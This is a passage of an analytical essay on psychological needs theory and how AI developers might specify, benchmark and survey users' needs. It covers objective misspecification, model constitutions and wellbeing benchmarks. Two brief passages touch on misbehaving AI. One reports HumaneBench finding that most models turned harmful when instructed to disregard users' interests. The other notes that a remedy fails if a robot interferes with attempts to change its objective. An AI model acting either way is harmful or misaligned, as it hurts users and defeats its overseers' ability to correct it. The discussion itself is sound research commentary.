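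Beneficence, the sense of having a positive effect on other people, passed only the test of satisfaction. Frank Martela and Richard Ryan's *The Benefits of Benevolence* (2015) found that it predicted well-being independently of the three needs. Their *Distinguishing between basic psychological needs and basic wellness enhancers* (2020) measured people's sense of having a negative effect on others, in samples of 444 and 426. People who felt this more strongly had more depression, anxiety and physical symptoms, but the links disappeared once the analysis accounted for frustration of the three needs. Martela and Ryan suggested calling beneficence a "basic wellness enhancer", which can improve people's lives but whose absence may do no separate harm.

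This conclusion may not follow, because the study measured only the feeling of harming others. Having nobody to help is a different situation, so the study can't show how the woman would fare if an efficient care robot took over her visits.

Novelty has done better so far. *Testing the need for novelty as a candidate need* (González-Cutre, Romero-Elías and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 598 Spanish adults with the BPNSFS, the standard questionnaire for the three needs. It added five statements about the satisfaction of novelty and five about its frustration, such as "I feel what I do is routine". The table shows how strongly each need predicted vitality and life satisfaction with the other needs held constant. A value of 0.33 means that people one standard deviation higher on that need were about a third of a standard deviation higher on the outcome. Brackets mark results that were not statistically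 significant.

| Need | Satisfaction and vitality | Frustration and vitality | Satisfaction and life satisfaction | Frustration and life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.30 | (−0.05) | 0.39 | (−0.07) |
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.32 |
| Relatedness | (−0.01) | (0.06) | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| Novelty | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.14 | −0.18 |

Satisfaction of novelty predicted vitality slightly better than satisfaction of any of the three existing needs, and frustration of novelty predicted low vitality about as well as frustration of competence did. Neither satisfaction nor frustration of relatedness was significantly linked to vitality. Novelty's links with vitality were no weaker among people who considered novelty unimportant. The links for novelty and the three existing needs were all stronger among people who were open to new experiences, so this difference seems to be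 no more reason to reject novelty as a universal need than to reject the others.

The study still doesn't fully test the effects of frustrating the need for novelty. González-Cutre and colleagues didn't measure depression or any other form of ill-being, so they could only show that people stuck in a routine had less vitality, were less satisfied and found less meaning in life. They also surveyed everyone only once. Novelty frustration was closely correlated with autonomy frustration (0.79), perhaps because a day full of chores feels both monotonous and forced. However, a statistical model that merged the two fitted the answers less well.

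*Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* adds the requirement that satisfying a need over a long period should bring lasting benefits in mental health and behaviour. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suspect that many new experiences are exciting but have no lasting effect. This matters for AI because a developer who added novelty to the list too early would have a reason to build an endless feed of short videos. Six years after the Spanish study, Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) still considered it an open question whether novelty helps people in general or only in particular settings.

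Contact with nature is another candidate. *Is nature relatedness a basic human psychological need?* (Baxter and Pelletier, 2018) reviews the research and concludes that it is. However, according to a summary by the Children & Nature Network, the evidence that nature reduces bad feelings is weaker than the evidence that it increases good ones, so it may be an enhancer like beneficence. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that beneficence and contact with nature could both be parts of relatedness. Relatedness would then include giving care as well as receiving it, and a connection with the natural world, so the list would cover more without getting longer.

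The existing needs don't always pass these tests either. Howard and colleagues describe a workplace study in which autonomy was generally necessary for employees' well-being but relatedness was not consistently necessary. Another study found all three needs necessary for thriving at work. If relatedness had been proposed as a new need in 2019, the Spanish results for vitality would have been weak initial evidence for it.

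Vansteenkiste and colleagues regard meaning as a result of satisfied needs. On that view, a system that looked after the needs would produce meaning without aiming at it. In the Spanish study, though, satisfaction of all four needs, together with age, sex, education and income group, accounted for only 32 per cent of the variation in how meaningful people found their lives, compared with 49 per cent of the variation in vitality. Some of the remainder is measurement error, but some could come from things like Mass and the dying neighbour.

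### Longer lists

Martela's own theory has room for more of these things. It extends the work of the Finnish sociologist Erik Allardt and groups the elements of well-being under four headings:

| Heading | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Having | Physical needs and safety |
| Loving | Inclusion, relatedness and prosociality |
| Doing | Autonomy and competence |
| Being | How people feel, and how they judge their lives |

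This list includes all three psychological needs, along with food and safety. The woman's visits to her neighbour count as prosociality, which means doing good to other people. Martela includes prosociality even though one of his main criteria for a need is that frustrating it causes harm, and his study with Ryan found no separate harm from frustrating beneficence.

Martela also wants to measure each part using people's own reports as well as outside facts, such as access to clean water. This is a sensible precaution for AI, because "being" makes good feelings part of the target, and a system that scored only feelings might produce them in whatever way was easiest.

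In *What is positive psychological functioning?*, Martela (2025) lists psychological needs and wants researchers to add or remove elements according to the evidence. He separates needs, which people satisfy through their surroundings, from attitudes that help them live well. That distinction would be useful to a developer, because a chatbot can help someone find company, but it would be strange to treat a gloomy outlook as an unmet need.

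In 2020 Pieter Desmet and Steven Fokkinga published an even longer list for product designers, a typology of thirteen fundamental needs: autonomy, beauty, comfort, community, competence, fitness, impact, morality, purpose, recognition, relatedness, security and stimulation. Each includes four more specific needs. Beauty isn't a separate item on any of the five lists in the first table, and purpose and morality fill two of the gaps.

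The typology works well as a set of prompts. A team designing a companion app could go through the thirteen needs in an afternoon and notice that it had thought about comfort and recognition but never about impact, meaning whether users get to do anything that matters to someone else. An irrelevant prompt wastes a few minutes, but a wrong item in a training objective would do much more harm because the system would keep pursuing it.

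Researchers have no agreed way to decide which of the thirteen needs are basic. In *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, Kermavnar, Avsec and colleagues (2024), who include Desmet, found 31 original questionnaires about psychological needs, 23 from self-determination theory and eight from rival theories. They concluded that researchers still don't agree on what separates a basic psychological need from any other. Developers are therefore unlikely to have a complete list soon.

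### What a strong optimiser does with a gap

In ordinary life, an incomplete list of needs does limited damage. A doctor whose checklist leaves out religion won't stop her patients from going to Mass. But an AI system that pushed hard to raise its score on that checklist might stop them, if the time they spent at Mass could go toward something on the list.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the best-known version of this worry in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that human values have many parts, and that a future shaped by a powerful system could be nearly worthless if even one of them were lost. His main example is boredom. A system with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. The dislike of repetition is very close to the need for novelty, which psychologists are still deciding whether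 to add to their list.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment is about a system that nobody can correct, and people have questioned how fragile values are. The researcher Katja Grace replied in 2019 that image generators had learned to draw convincing human faces, although nobody could have written down everything that makes a face look right. Perhaps a system could learn values the same way. Her reply is fair for systems that learn from large amounts of human behaviour, but it gives less support to replacing what the system has learned with a list of three or ten needs.

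Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the worry into a theorem. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The model makes these assumptions:

- The person is better off with more of any attribute, if nothing else changes.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute always uses some of them up.
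- The robot's objective never changes, and it rewards only increases in the attributes it mentions.
- The robot keeps going until it has pushed its score as high as the world allows.

If the process settles down, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still reduce an omitted attribute a little and spend the freed resources on one that the objective includes, so the process wouldn't have settled.

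This outcome isn't always a disaster, since the lowest level of some things is tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person's well-being can fall below any given level when trade-offs that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being so, and when at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns, under some further conditions, are enough to create such trade-offs.

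To see how the damage builds up, suppose the woman has twelve free hours a week for friends, study, exercise and prayer. The value of each activity is the square root of the hours she spends on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The value of her week is the sum of the four. Her scheduling assistant's list of needs covers every activity except prayer.

| Hours for friends, study, exercise and prayer | Assistant's score | True value |
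|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 | 6.93 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 | 5.61 | 6.84 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

If she begins with an even split, the assistant moves her to four hours of each other activity and no prayer. Its score rises from 5.20 to 6.00, while the true value of her week falls from 6.93 to 6.00. Removing the first hour and a half of prayer lowers that value by 0.09, and removing the rest lowers it by 0.84. A weak optimiser that used the same list but stopped halfway would have done almost no harm.

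If she had been praying for nine hours a week and neglecting everything else, the assistant would have helped her a great deal at first, then kept going until all the benefit was gone. Anyone who tested it during the first month would have been impressed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designers put in the objective, total value eventually falls below where it started.

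The loss in the woman's case is only about 13 per cent, because a square root can't fall below zero. If the value of each activity were the logarithm of its hours, the loss would have no limit, because a logarithm falls without end as the hours approach zero. A logarithm describes the value of sleep or food better than the value of prayer.

But sleep and food are also the omissions a system is most likely to correct for. The theorem assumes that more of one thing always leaves less for the others, but people who sleep well get more out of their friends, studies and exercise. An assistant that accounted for this would protect sleep even if it weren't on the list. Things people value for their own sake don't have this protection, so prayer, play and an accurate view of the world are probably in more danger than sleep.

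### Working with an incomplete list

One reply is to use the list as a floor. The assistant could make sure that the woman had at least two hours each for friends, study and exercise, and leave the other six to her. She could then choose the even split, which is the best week available. Leaving an item off the list does less harm with a floor than with a score, because once she has her minimum of the listed things, the system has no reason to take more from the unlisted ones. The assistant would no longer threaten her prayers, though other things could still crowd them out of her evenings.

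Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider limits on what the robot may change. If it has to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any rise in its score is a real gain. The assistant could rearrange the nine hours for friends, study and exercise but would have to leave the three for prayer alone. But the developer has to protect things without knowing what they are. This is fairly easy for a calendar, since the assistant can leave alone any appointment it doesn't understand. It is much harder for a companion chatbot, which affects people's moods, habits and beliefs all at once.

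Their other remedy, which never requires a complete list, is to keep changing the objective. At regular intervals, the person tells the robot to pursue whichever attributes would now add most to her life for the resources they use. When the woman is down to an hour and a half of prayer, another hour of it is worth more to her than another hour of anything else. If she says so, prayer goes onto the list and the assistant starts giving her back time for it.

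This works only if the robot does not waste what it takes from one attribute, does not interfere when the person tries to change its objective, and changes the world slowly compared with the time she takes to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

Needs theorists already revise their lists, but slowly. Beneficence looked like a basic need in 2015 and had lost that status by 2020, while novelty was proposed in 2016 and is still being tested. An assistant that reorganised somebody's week every Monday could do its damage long before the next revision. Users can object much sooner, so a developer who relied on revision would have to let them add things to the list, including things that no theorist recognises as a need. The woman could then tell her assistant to leave Sunday mornings alone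 without having to prove that Mass is good for her.

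## Can needs be measured well enough to train and test AI systems?

Developers can't tell from a list of needs, even one that users can edit, whether a system is meeting those needs. Before a need like relatedness can be used in training or testing, someone has to turn it into something that people or software can check, such as an instruction about how to treat a user's friendships, a score for a reply, a question that users answer every few months, or a national figure for loneliness.

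| Method | What someone observes | What they have to infer | How long a result takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles for training | Whether the model's behaviour fits the text | That behaviour of this kind is good for users | Weeks |
| Rubrics for scoring replies | What the model writes | That such replies leave people better off | Minutes to days |
| Surveys of users over time | People's answers about their own lives | That the system caused any change in them | Weeks to years |
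| Indicators for whole populations | National averages | That AI caused the change, and which product did | A year or more |

Observing people is slow, so developers who want quick feedback have to observe the model instead. They then have to assume that the model's behavior is linked to how well people's needs are met, and there is little evidence yet about how strong that link is.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

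Developers already train models on written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes Claude's constitution as crucial to training. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh, among other things, the immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing of the person it is helping. Attending to wellbeing means giving weight to the user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. If a user says they will be fired unless their code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Respecting autonomy means letting users decide matters within their own lives. Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way.

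This guidance mentions well-being without adopting any theory of needs. It doesn't list what flourishing consists of or set minimum levels, and it describes the weight flourishing should get only as "appropriate". It treats autonomy as a right to decide, whereas self-determination theory defines it as the experience of acting willingly, so someone can have the right to decide and still lack autonomy in the theory's sense because they feel pressured.

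The lack of detail is partly deliberate. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because a model trained on a narrow rule may also learn something broader from it. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. A rule that it must always encourage users to ring a friend could have a similar effect. But they accept that judgement is harder than rules to predict and evaluate. There would be no standard for checking whether Claude had given appropriate weight to the lonely user's sleep.

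OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means leaving people better able to understand their situation, make their own choices and act on them. Care means considering the situation of everyone the model's work affects, following the relevant social and professional norms, and producing dependable work. Agency in this sense is close to Doyal and Gough's autonomy, but OpenAI's definitions don't use a theory of needs either. OpenAI describes faithfulness to intent as the foundation.

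The new Spec does cover long-term interests. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. This resembles Gabriel's informed preferences, except that the user has to do the reflecting. With the lonely user, such a model could mention at 2 a.m. that the user has work in the morning, but would keep talking if the user still wanted to.

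Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness for anyone concerned with needs, because in many difficult cases people want something other than what they need.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so someone has to test them.

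### Testing what models write

Researchers have rarely based such tests on a theory of needs. *PAPERSPLEASE* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologist Clayton Alderfer's theory, which sorts needs into existence (such as food and safety), relatedness and growth, with existence at the base. Its setting comes from a video game in which the player is an immigration inspector in a fictional dystopia. The model reads a short plea from someone without the right papers and decides whether to let them in. One applicant is starving after a three-year drought, another is looking for a lost mentor, and a third is a programmer invited to a technology summit. The model is told that approving people without documents has serious consequences, but that it may make a very limited number of exceptions on moral grounds.

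Myung and colleagues wrote 15 of these stories by hand and used GPT-4o-mini to expand them to 300. They tested six models on one story at a time, then had the models choose one applicant from each of 100 sets of three.

| Model | Judging applicants one at a time | Choosing one of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Existence first (99 per cent admitted), then growth, then relatedness | Mostly existence |
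| Qwen3 14B | Existence, then growth, then relatedness | Mostly existence |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Admitted nobody | Mostly existence |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Existence, then growth, then relatedness | More evenly spread |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Growth just ahead of existence, relatedness last | More evenly spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reverse of Alderfer's order, but over 75 per cent admitted in every group | More evenly spread |

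Claude's results show how much a model's apparent priorities depend on the question. In the individual cases, its decisions seemed to depend only on rules, but when it had to choose one applicant, it mostly chose the hungry one. Myung and colleagues also repeated the stories with the applicant's gender, race or religion stated. Llama 4 Maverick became less likely to admit people labelled Black, Asian or Hindu, whatever their needs. That finding would be useful even to a developer who has no interest in Alderfer's theory.

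It is weaker as a test of whether models rank needs correctly. Myung and colleagues compare the models with "human expectations", but they take these from Alderfer's theory rather than asking people to judge the same cases. Real inspectors might also favour the hungry applicant for legal reasons, since attending a technology summit is a weak justification for arriving without papers. A model's ranking of strangers' needs at a border is also a poor guide to how it treats a user who can't sleep.

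Benchmarks about users' own lives usually start from flourishing instead of needs. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, introduced one that scores models on seven dimensions. The latest results, in Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), cover 36 models. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, scores single replies by a general standard of flourishing and again by a Christian one, using other AI models as judges. These are the average scores out of 100:

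| Dimension | General standard | Christian standard |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 81 | 75 |
| Relationships | 84 | 75 |
| Character | 70 | 61 |
| Finances | 84 | 72 |
| Meaning | 74 | 59 |
| Happiness | 82 | 66 |
| Faith | 80 | 50 |

The best models scored 83 or 84 overall by the general standard, and none scored above 78 by the Christian one. Gloo concludes that current models lean towards secular values, which seems right. The results also suggest that a flourishing score means little unless the developer says whose idea of flourishing it uses, though that choice matters much less for health than for faith or happiness.

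The judge models may also change. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the share of one model's answers that the judge rated as relevant to faith rose from 24 to 39 per cent. Gloo hadn't changed its own settings and couldn't explain the rise, but noted that it doesn't control how the judge models change. A developer who relied on such a score could mistake a change in the judge for an improvement in the model.

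Companies that build products on a model add their own instructions, so the model's default behaviour is also only part of what users meet. HumaneBench, from a Silicon Valley collective called Building Humane Technology, tests how such instructions change a model's behaviour. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, it put 800 prompts about matters such as body image, unhealthy attachment and relationship stress to 15 models. Many scored higher when told to prioritise humane principles. When told to disregard users' interests, 67 per cent of the models began to act harmfully, as ForkLog reported, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well. A developer that wanted to treat needs as a floor would have to pass this kind of test, because otherwise any company selling AI companions could remove that protection with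 one sentence.

The most thorough of these benchmarks examines whole conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 460 desirable behaviours and 349 undesirable ones. For each behaviour, an AI model plays six different users, three teenagers and three adults, who put the tested model under pressure. Another model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

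| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Agency and learning roughly correspond to autonomy and competence, so the models did worst on two of the three needs in self-determination theory. They did much better on mental and emotional health, showing the desirable behaviour 79.1 per cent of the time. But in emotional conversations they asked the user to keep talking in all but 1.7 per cent of cases.

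In one conversation, a model first asked a student for their own ideas, then supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. The first reply would have earned full marks under a rubric for single replies. The percentages do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the models fail.

### Can a model tell whether a reply met someone's need?

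AI models score all these benchmarks of users' welfare, because having people read 48,540 conversations every time a developer changed something would be too expensive. Two of HumaneBench's three judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also among the four models that held up under pressure. Those two may well have deserved their results, but a judge could favour responses written in its own style.

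MIT Media Lab checked its judge fairly carefully. The project's own experts agreed with 80.5 per cent of the verdicts they assessed and disagreed with 6.9 per cent. When the judge assessed the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time in 82.5 per cent of cases. A panel of outside experts then rated examples of 18 behaviours. The majority matched the judge 83.3 per cent of the time, which is less reassuring where that majority was narrow. The experts often disagreed with one another, and their agreement ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

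Members of the public can do the scoring instead. Prolific's *HUMAINE* ranks models using feedback from a representative pool of people. This avoids having models judge other models, but it partly tracks user satisfaction, which brings back the problem that focusing on needs was supposed to solve.

A judge could agree with every expert and still be wrong about users. Testing this would require comparing its scores with what the same users later report about their lives, and none of these benchmarks includes a published comparison of that kind. MIT Media Lab calls its measures "behavioral proxies" and warns that a model can pass a test of supporting agency without its users becoming any more autonomous.

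Other research suggests that the match may be poor. In Chi and colleagues' experiment on New Year's goals, an AI judge and human raters agreed that the AI's goals were better, but the people who received them cared less about them and did less. The raters scored how well-formed the goals were, so the experiment didn't test whether they could judge need support. Pinquart and Nguyen's parenting studies come closer to testing that. The link between parents' support for autonomy and children's problems was much weaker when different people reported on the two, and a model reading transcripts is in a similar position to an outside observer.

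A company could run the missing test quite cheaply. It would ask users about their needs, have a judge model score their conversations for a month (with their permission), and then ask the same questions again. About 780 users would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between the judge's scores and the change in users' answers. If there was no such correlation, the company would know not to train on the rubric. It should run the test before any training, because a model trained on the judge's scores may learn to get high scores without meeting users' needs.

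### How many users a survey needs

Surveys come much closer to measuring whether needs are met. A developer could give users the BPNSFS, the standard questionnaire for the three psychological needs, and repeat it after some months. It would be hard to tell what caused any change, since people also move house, fall in love and lose their jobs. Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't help much, because people who are already lonely may use an AI companion more.

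Random assignment solves that problem. Suppose a company gives half of a group of users, chosen by lot, a version of its chatbot that encourages them to see friends. Three months later it compares the two halves' answers about relatedness. The number of people it needs in each half is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at 5 per cent, which means that a version with no effect would wrongly appear to have one in 5 tests out of 100. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists.

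| Difference in need satisfaction (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 |

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.7, it amounts to 0.07 of a point. The questionnaire has four statements about satisfied relatedness, so the average would rise by that much if 28 in every 100 users raised one of their four answers by one step. Few of them would notice, but the total effect across 100 million users would be large.

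Nearly 30 per cent of Chi and colleagues' participants dropped out within two weeks. At that rate, the company would have to recruit about 2,200 people for each group to end up with 1,570. Those who drop out may also be those doing worst. But if the company also surveys everyone at the start, and the early and late answers correlate at 0.7, about 800 people in each group would be enough. Effects that reach only some users are the bigger problem. If the new version raises relatedness by 0.1 among the fifth of users who talk to it about their lives, and does nothing for people who only want help with spreadsheets, the average difference is 0.02 and each group needs 39,000 people.

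Large developers have enough users for any of these studies, but they can't use the answers to reward single replies, as preference-based training does with ratings. Someone who gets ten replies a day gets 280 in four weeks. If each of those replies contributed an equal share of the 0.1 difference, detecting the effect of one would take about 123 million people in each group. Some replies matter far more than others, especially in a crisis, but the survey can't show which ones.

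Surveys of needs are therefore much better suited to comparing versions of a system, but even then the results may arrive too late. Gloo tested 20 models in December 2025, and only five of them were still available for testing the following June. A company that spent six months surveying the users of one model might withdraw it before the results came in. It would do better to test design choices that carry over from model to model, such as whether a companion suggests ending a conversation at midnight. It could also use the results to correct the rubrics, which produce scores quickly enough to be used in training.

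### Adding needs to national statistics

For decades, governments judged progress mainly by gross domestic product, which counts some spending that nobody wants, such as the cost of crime. Time spent with a chatbot has a similar flaw as a measure, since it goes up when a user can't sleep.

Most rich countries now also survey people's well-being. The usual questions cover how satisfied people are with their lives, how they have been feeling, and a vaguer third category that statisticians call "eudaimonic" well-being. In *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, Martela and Ryan report that researchers have found at least 45 ways of defining this category. The UK's statistics office covers it with one question about how far people feel the things they do are worthwhile.

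Martela and Ryan argue that the third category mixes up whether people find life meaningful with whether they are functioning well psychologically. They propose that national surveys measure functioning partly by asking about autonomy, competence and relatedness. They don't insist on exactly those three needs, but they want clear criteria for what goes on the list, so that countries stop making up their own lists and the results become comparable. They also expect answers about needs to be more useful to policymakers, presumably because a low score for relatedness shows more clearly what to fix than a low score for happiness does.

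Such data would give developers a baseline. If a developer found that its users in their seventies reported little relatedness, it could check whether this was normal for people of that age in their country. The figures would also come from someone with no stake in the product, and anyone could look them up.

National surveys could hardly ever show what a particular product had done. Suppose one person in twenty uses a companion app that lowers their relatedness by 0.1 standard deviations. The national average would fall by 0.005 standard deviations, and a statistics office would have to survey about 630,000 people before the app appeared and another 630,000 afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. If the harm were five times as large, about 25,000 people each time would be enough, which some countries could manage. But the survey still couldn't separate the app's effect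 from the effects of rising rents or closing pubs.

The data would be more informative if countries had different AI policies. If one country banned companion apps for under-18s and its neighbour did not, researchers could compare how teenagers' relatedness changed in each. They would need survey data on teenagers' relatedness from both countries for some years before the ban.

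## What to do when needs conflict

A developer who could measure every user's needs perfectly would still have to decide what a system should do when meeting one need leaves another unmet. Suppose a translator asks an AI assistant to compare two ways of working next year. She could translate novels at home, which would give her freedom and absorbing work but hardly any company, or take an agency job that would give her a moderate amount of all three. Her need for relatedness conflicts with her needs for autonomy and competence.

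At three one morning, a woman's father asks the assistant to wake her because he can't sleep and wants to talk. His need for company conflicts with her need for sleep. A week later, he tells the assistant to stop reminding him about his blood pressure tablets, which make him dizzy. This time, his need for health conflicts with his own refusal of the reminders.

A formula for weighing needs can help with the translator's choice of work, because she would experience both the benefits and the losses. A formula that takes sleep from her to give him company is harder to justify. Once he has refused, a formula may be the wrong tool altogether.

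### Ranking the needs

The psychologist Abraham Maslow ranked human needs in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943). Physiological needs such as food come first, followed by safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation, which means making full use of one's abilities. People turn to a higher need once they have mostly satisfied the lower ones. In Maslow's invented example, an average citizen had satisfied 85 per cent of his physiological needs, 70 per cent of his safety needs and 50 per cent of his love needs. Maslow allowed for exceptions, such as martyrs.

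Maslow was describing which needs motivate people at a given time, not which needs should be met first. A strict ranking would make a poor rule for an AI system, because it would put the smallest gain in safety ahead of any gain in companionship. An assistant following it would discourage the father from going into the garden, where he talks to the neighbours, because the path is sometimes slippery.

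Deci and Ryan think their three psychological needs matter whatever else is going on in someone's life, as the textbook chapter *Self-Determination Theory* explains. Tay and Diener's worldwide poll supports this view, since even among people who were short of food, those with friends and respect tended to feel better.

Max-Neef and colleagues also reject ranking needs, except that they put subsistence, meaning staying alive, first. They argue that any need can become overwhelming if someone is deprived enough, and that a total lack of affection can drive people to destroy themselves. When needs conflict, they would look for a synergic satisfier, which meets several needs at once. For example, the translator could rent a desk in a shared office two days a week and translate her novels there. Her father could join a phone line for other people who are awake at three.

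An assistant should nearly always look for an option that meets both needs before weighing one against the other. But there may not be one, because staffing a help desk costs money and on some nights nobody but the assistant will be available.

### Does balance matter?

Self-determination theorists hold that the three psychological needs don't conflict by nature. People can satisfy all three, and when they can't, the cause is usually their circumstances. A parent who shows affection only when a child obeys, for instance, forces the child to choose between relatedness and autonomy. On this view, the two jobs on offer cause the translator's problem.

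*The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) argues that psychological health requires meeting all three needs and that "one or two are not enough". According to Vansteenkiste and colleagues, someone who feels capable at a dull task and close to the person who wants it done, but not free to refuse, may only partly make the task their own. They may do it to please the other person or to avoid guilt.

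If all three needs are necessary, a person whose needs are evenly satisfied might do better than someone with the same total satisfaction but one large gap. Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec proposed this "balance hypothesis" in 2006 and found support for it among students. The main alternative is the additive hypothesis, in which each need contributes separately and balance makes no difference.

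Dysvik, Kuvaas and Gagné (2013), in *An investigation of the unique, synergistic, and balanced relationships*, tested three ideas on 1,254 Norwegian employees: that each need matters on its own, that each works only in combination with the others, and that balance among them matters. They measured how interesting people found their work for its own sake. Autonomy and relatedness were each independently linked to interest, but competence was linked to it only among people with a lot of autonomy. Balance among the needs had no additional link with interest.

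Both of their surveys questioned people only once, and a person's balance may change from day to day. *The sum is larger than its parts* (Kratsiotis, Rivkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore followed 85 employees over ten workdays and collected 572 daily records. People reported how well their needs were satisfied and their mood at the end of work, then their vitality in the evening. On days when their needs were more evenly satisfied, they were in a slightly better mood, and a better mood went with more vitality that evening.

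The effect was small. The three needs and the other measures in the model explained 25.2 per cent of the variation in mood, and adding balance raised this to 25.5 per cent. For vitality, the figure rose from 31.9 to 33.4 per cent.

Kratsiotis and colleagues also sorted the days into five types. Two of them resemble the translator's options, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Type of day | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Good mood | Evening vitality |
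|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, medium | 3.05 | 2.89 | 2.71 | 2.47 | 2.27 |
| Unbalanced | 4.35 | 4.30 | 2.07 | 2.41 | 2.23 |

People had far more autonomy and competence on unbalanced days, yet they felt no better. This is the study's most striking evidence for balance, but only about 7 per cent of the days, or roughly 40, were unbalanced, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in mood. Balance was also hard to separate from relatedness, because the two had a daily correlation of 0.37, while balance had almost no correlation with autonomy or competence. The balanced days were therefore mostly days when people felt closer to their colleagues.

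On this evidence, a developer shouldn't reward balance directly. The quickest way to even out the translator's three scores would be to make her less free and less capable until all of them were equally bad. Kratsiotis and colleagues warn against such levelling down and recommend increasing satisfaction of the least satisfied need instead.

### Four rules and two plans

Suppose the assistant scores the translator's options out of 10 for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Plan A, the novels, gets 9, 9 and 2. Plan B, the agency, gets 6, 6 and 6. An aggregation rule turns each set of scores into a single figure:

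| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores, divide by three) | 6.67 | 6.00 | A |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores, take the cube root) | 5.45 | 6.00 | B |
| Worst score | 2 | 6 | B |
| Number of needs at 5 or above | 2 | 3 | B |
| Number of needs at 7 or above | 2 | 0 | A |

The measurements are the same in every row, but the recommendation changes because each rule relies on a different assumption about how to compare needs.

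The arithmetic mean treats one point of autonomy as worth one point of relatedness, however much of either she already has, so more freedom can easily make up for loneliness in the score. The result also depends on the weights. If relatedness carried more than three-sevenths of the total weight, Plan B would score higher.

The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so going from 2 to 4 on relatedness is worth as much as going from 4 to 8. A score of zero on any need makes the whole result zero, which fits the idea that each need is necessary. But proportions make sense only if the scale has a true zero, where the need isn't met at all, and psychological questionnaires don't have one. If the same answers were scored from 4 to 14 instead of from 0 to 10, Plan A would score 13, 13 and 6, Plan B would score 10 on every need, and Plan A would win by 10.05 to 10.

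To compare plans by their worst score, a developer has to know that a 6 for autonomy is as good as a 6 for relatedness, but doesn't need to know how much each point is worth. Only the lowest score counts, so a life that scored 2 on all three needs would tie with Plan A.

Counting requires the least information, since the developer only has to know whether each score reaches the threshold. The result depends heavily on where the threshold is, as the last two rows of the table show. A fall from 4 to 0 would not change the result, because 4 is already below both thresholds.

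The diary study roughly indicates which rule best matches people's experience. Both means rate the unbalanced days well above the balanced ones, while the worst score rates them lower. People's moods were about the same on both kinds of day, so the best rule for those employees would lie between the geometric mean and the worst score. Forty days are too few to build a system on, but a company with millions of users could repeat the comparison.

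### Choices with no good answer

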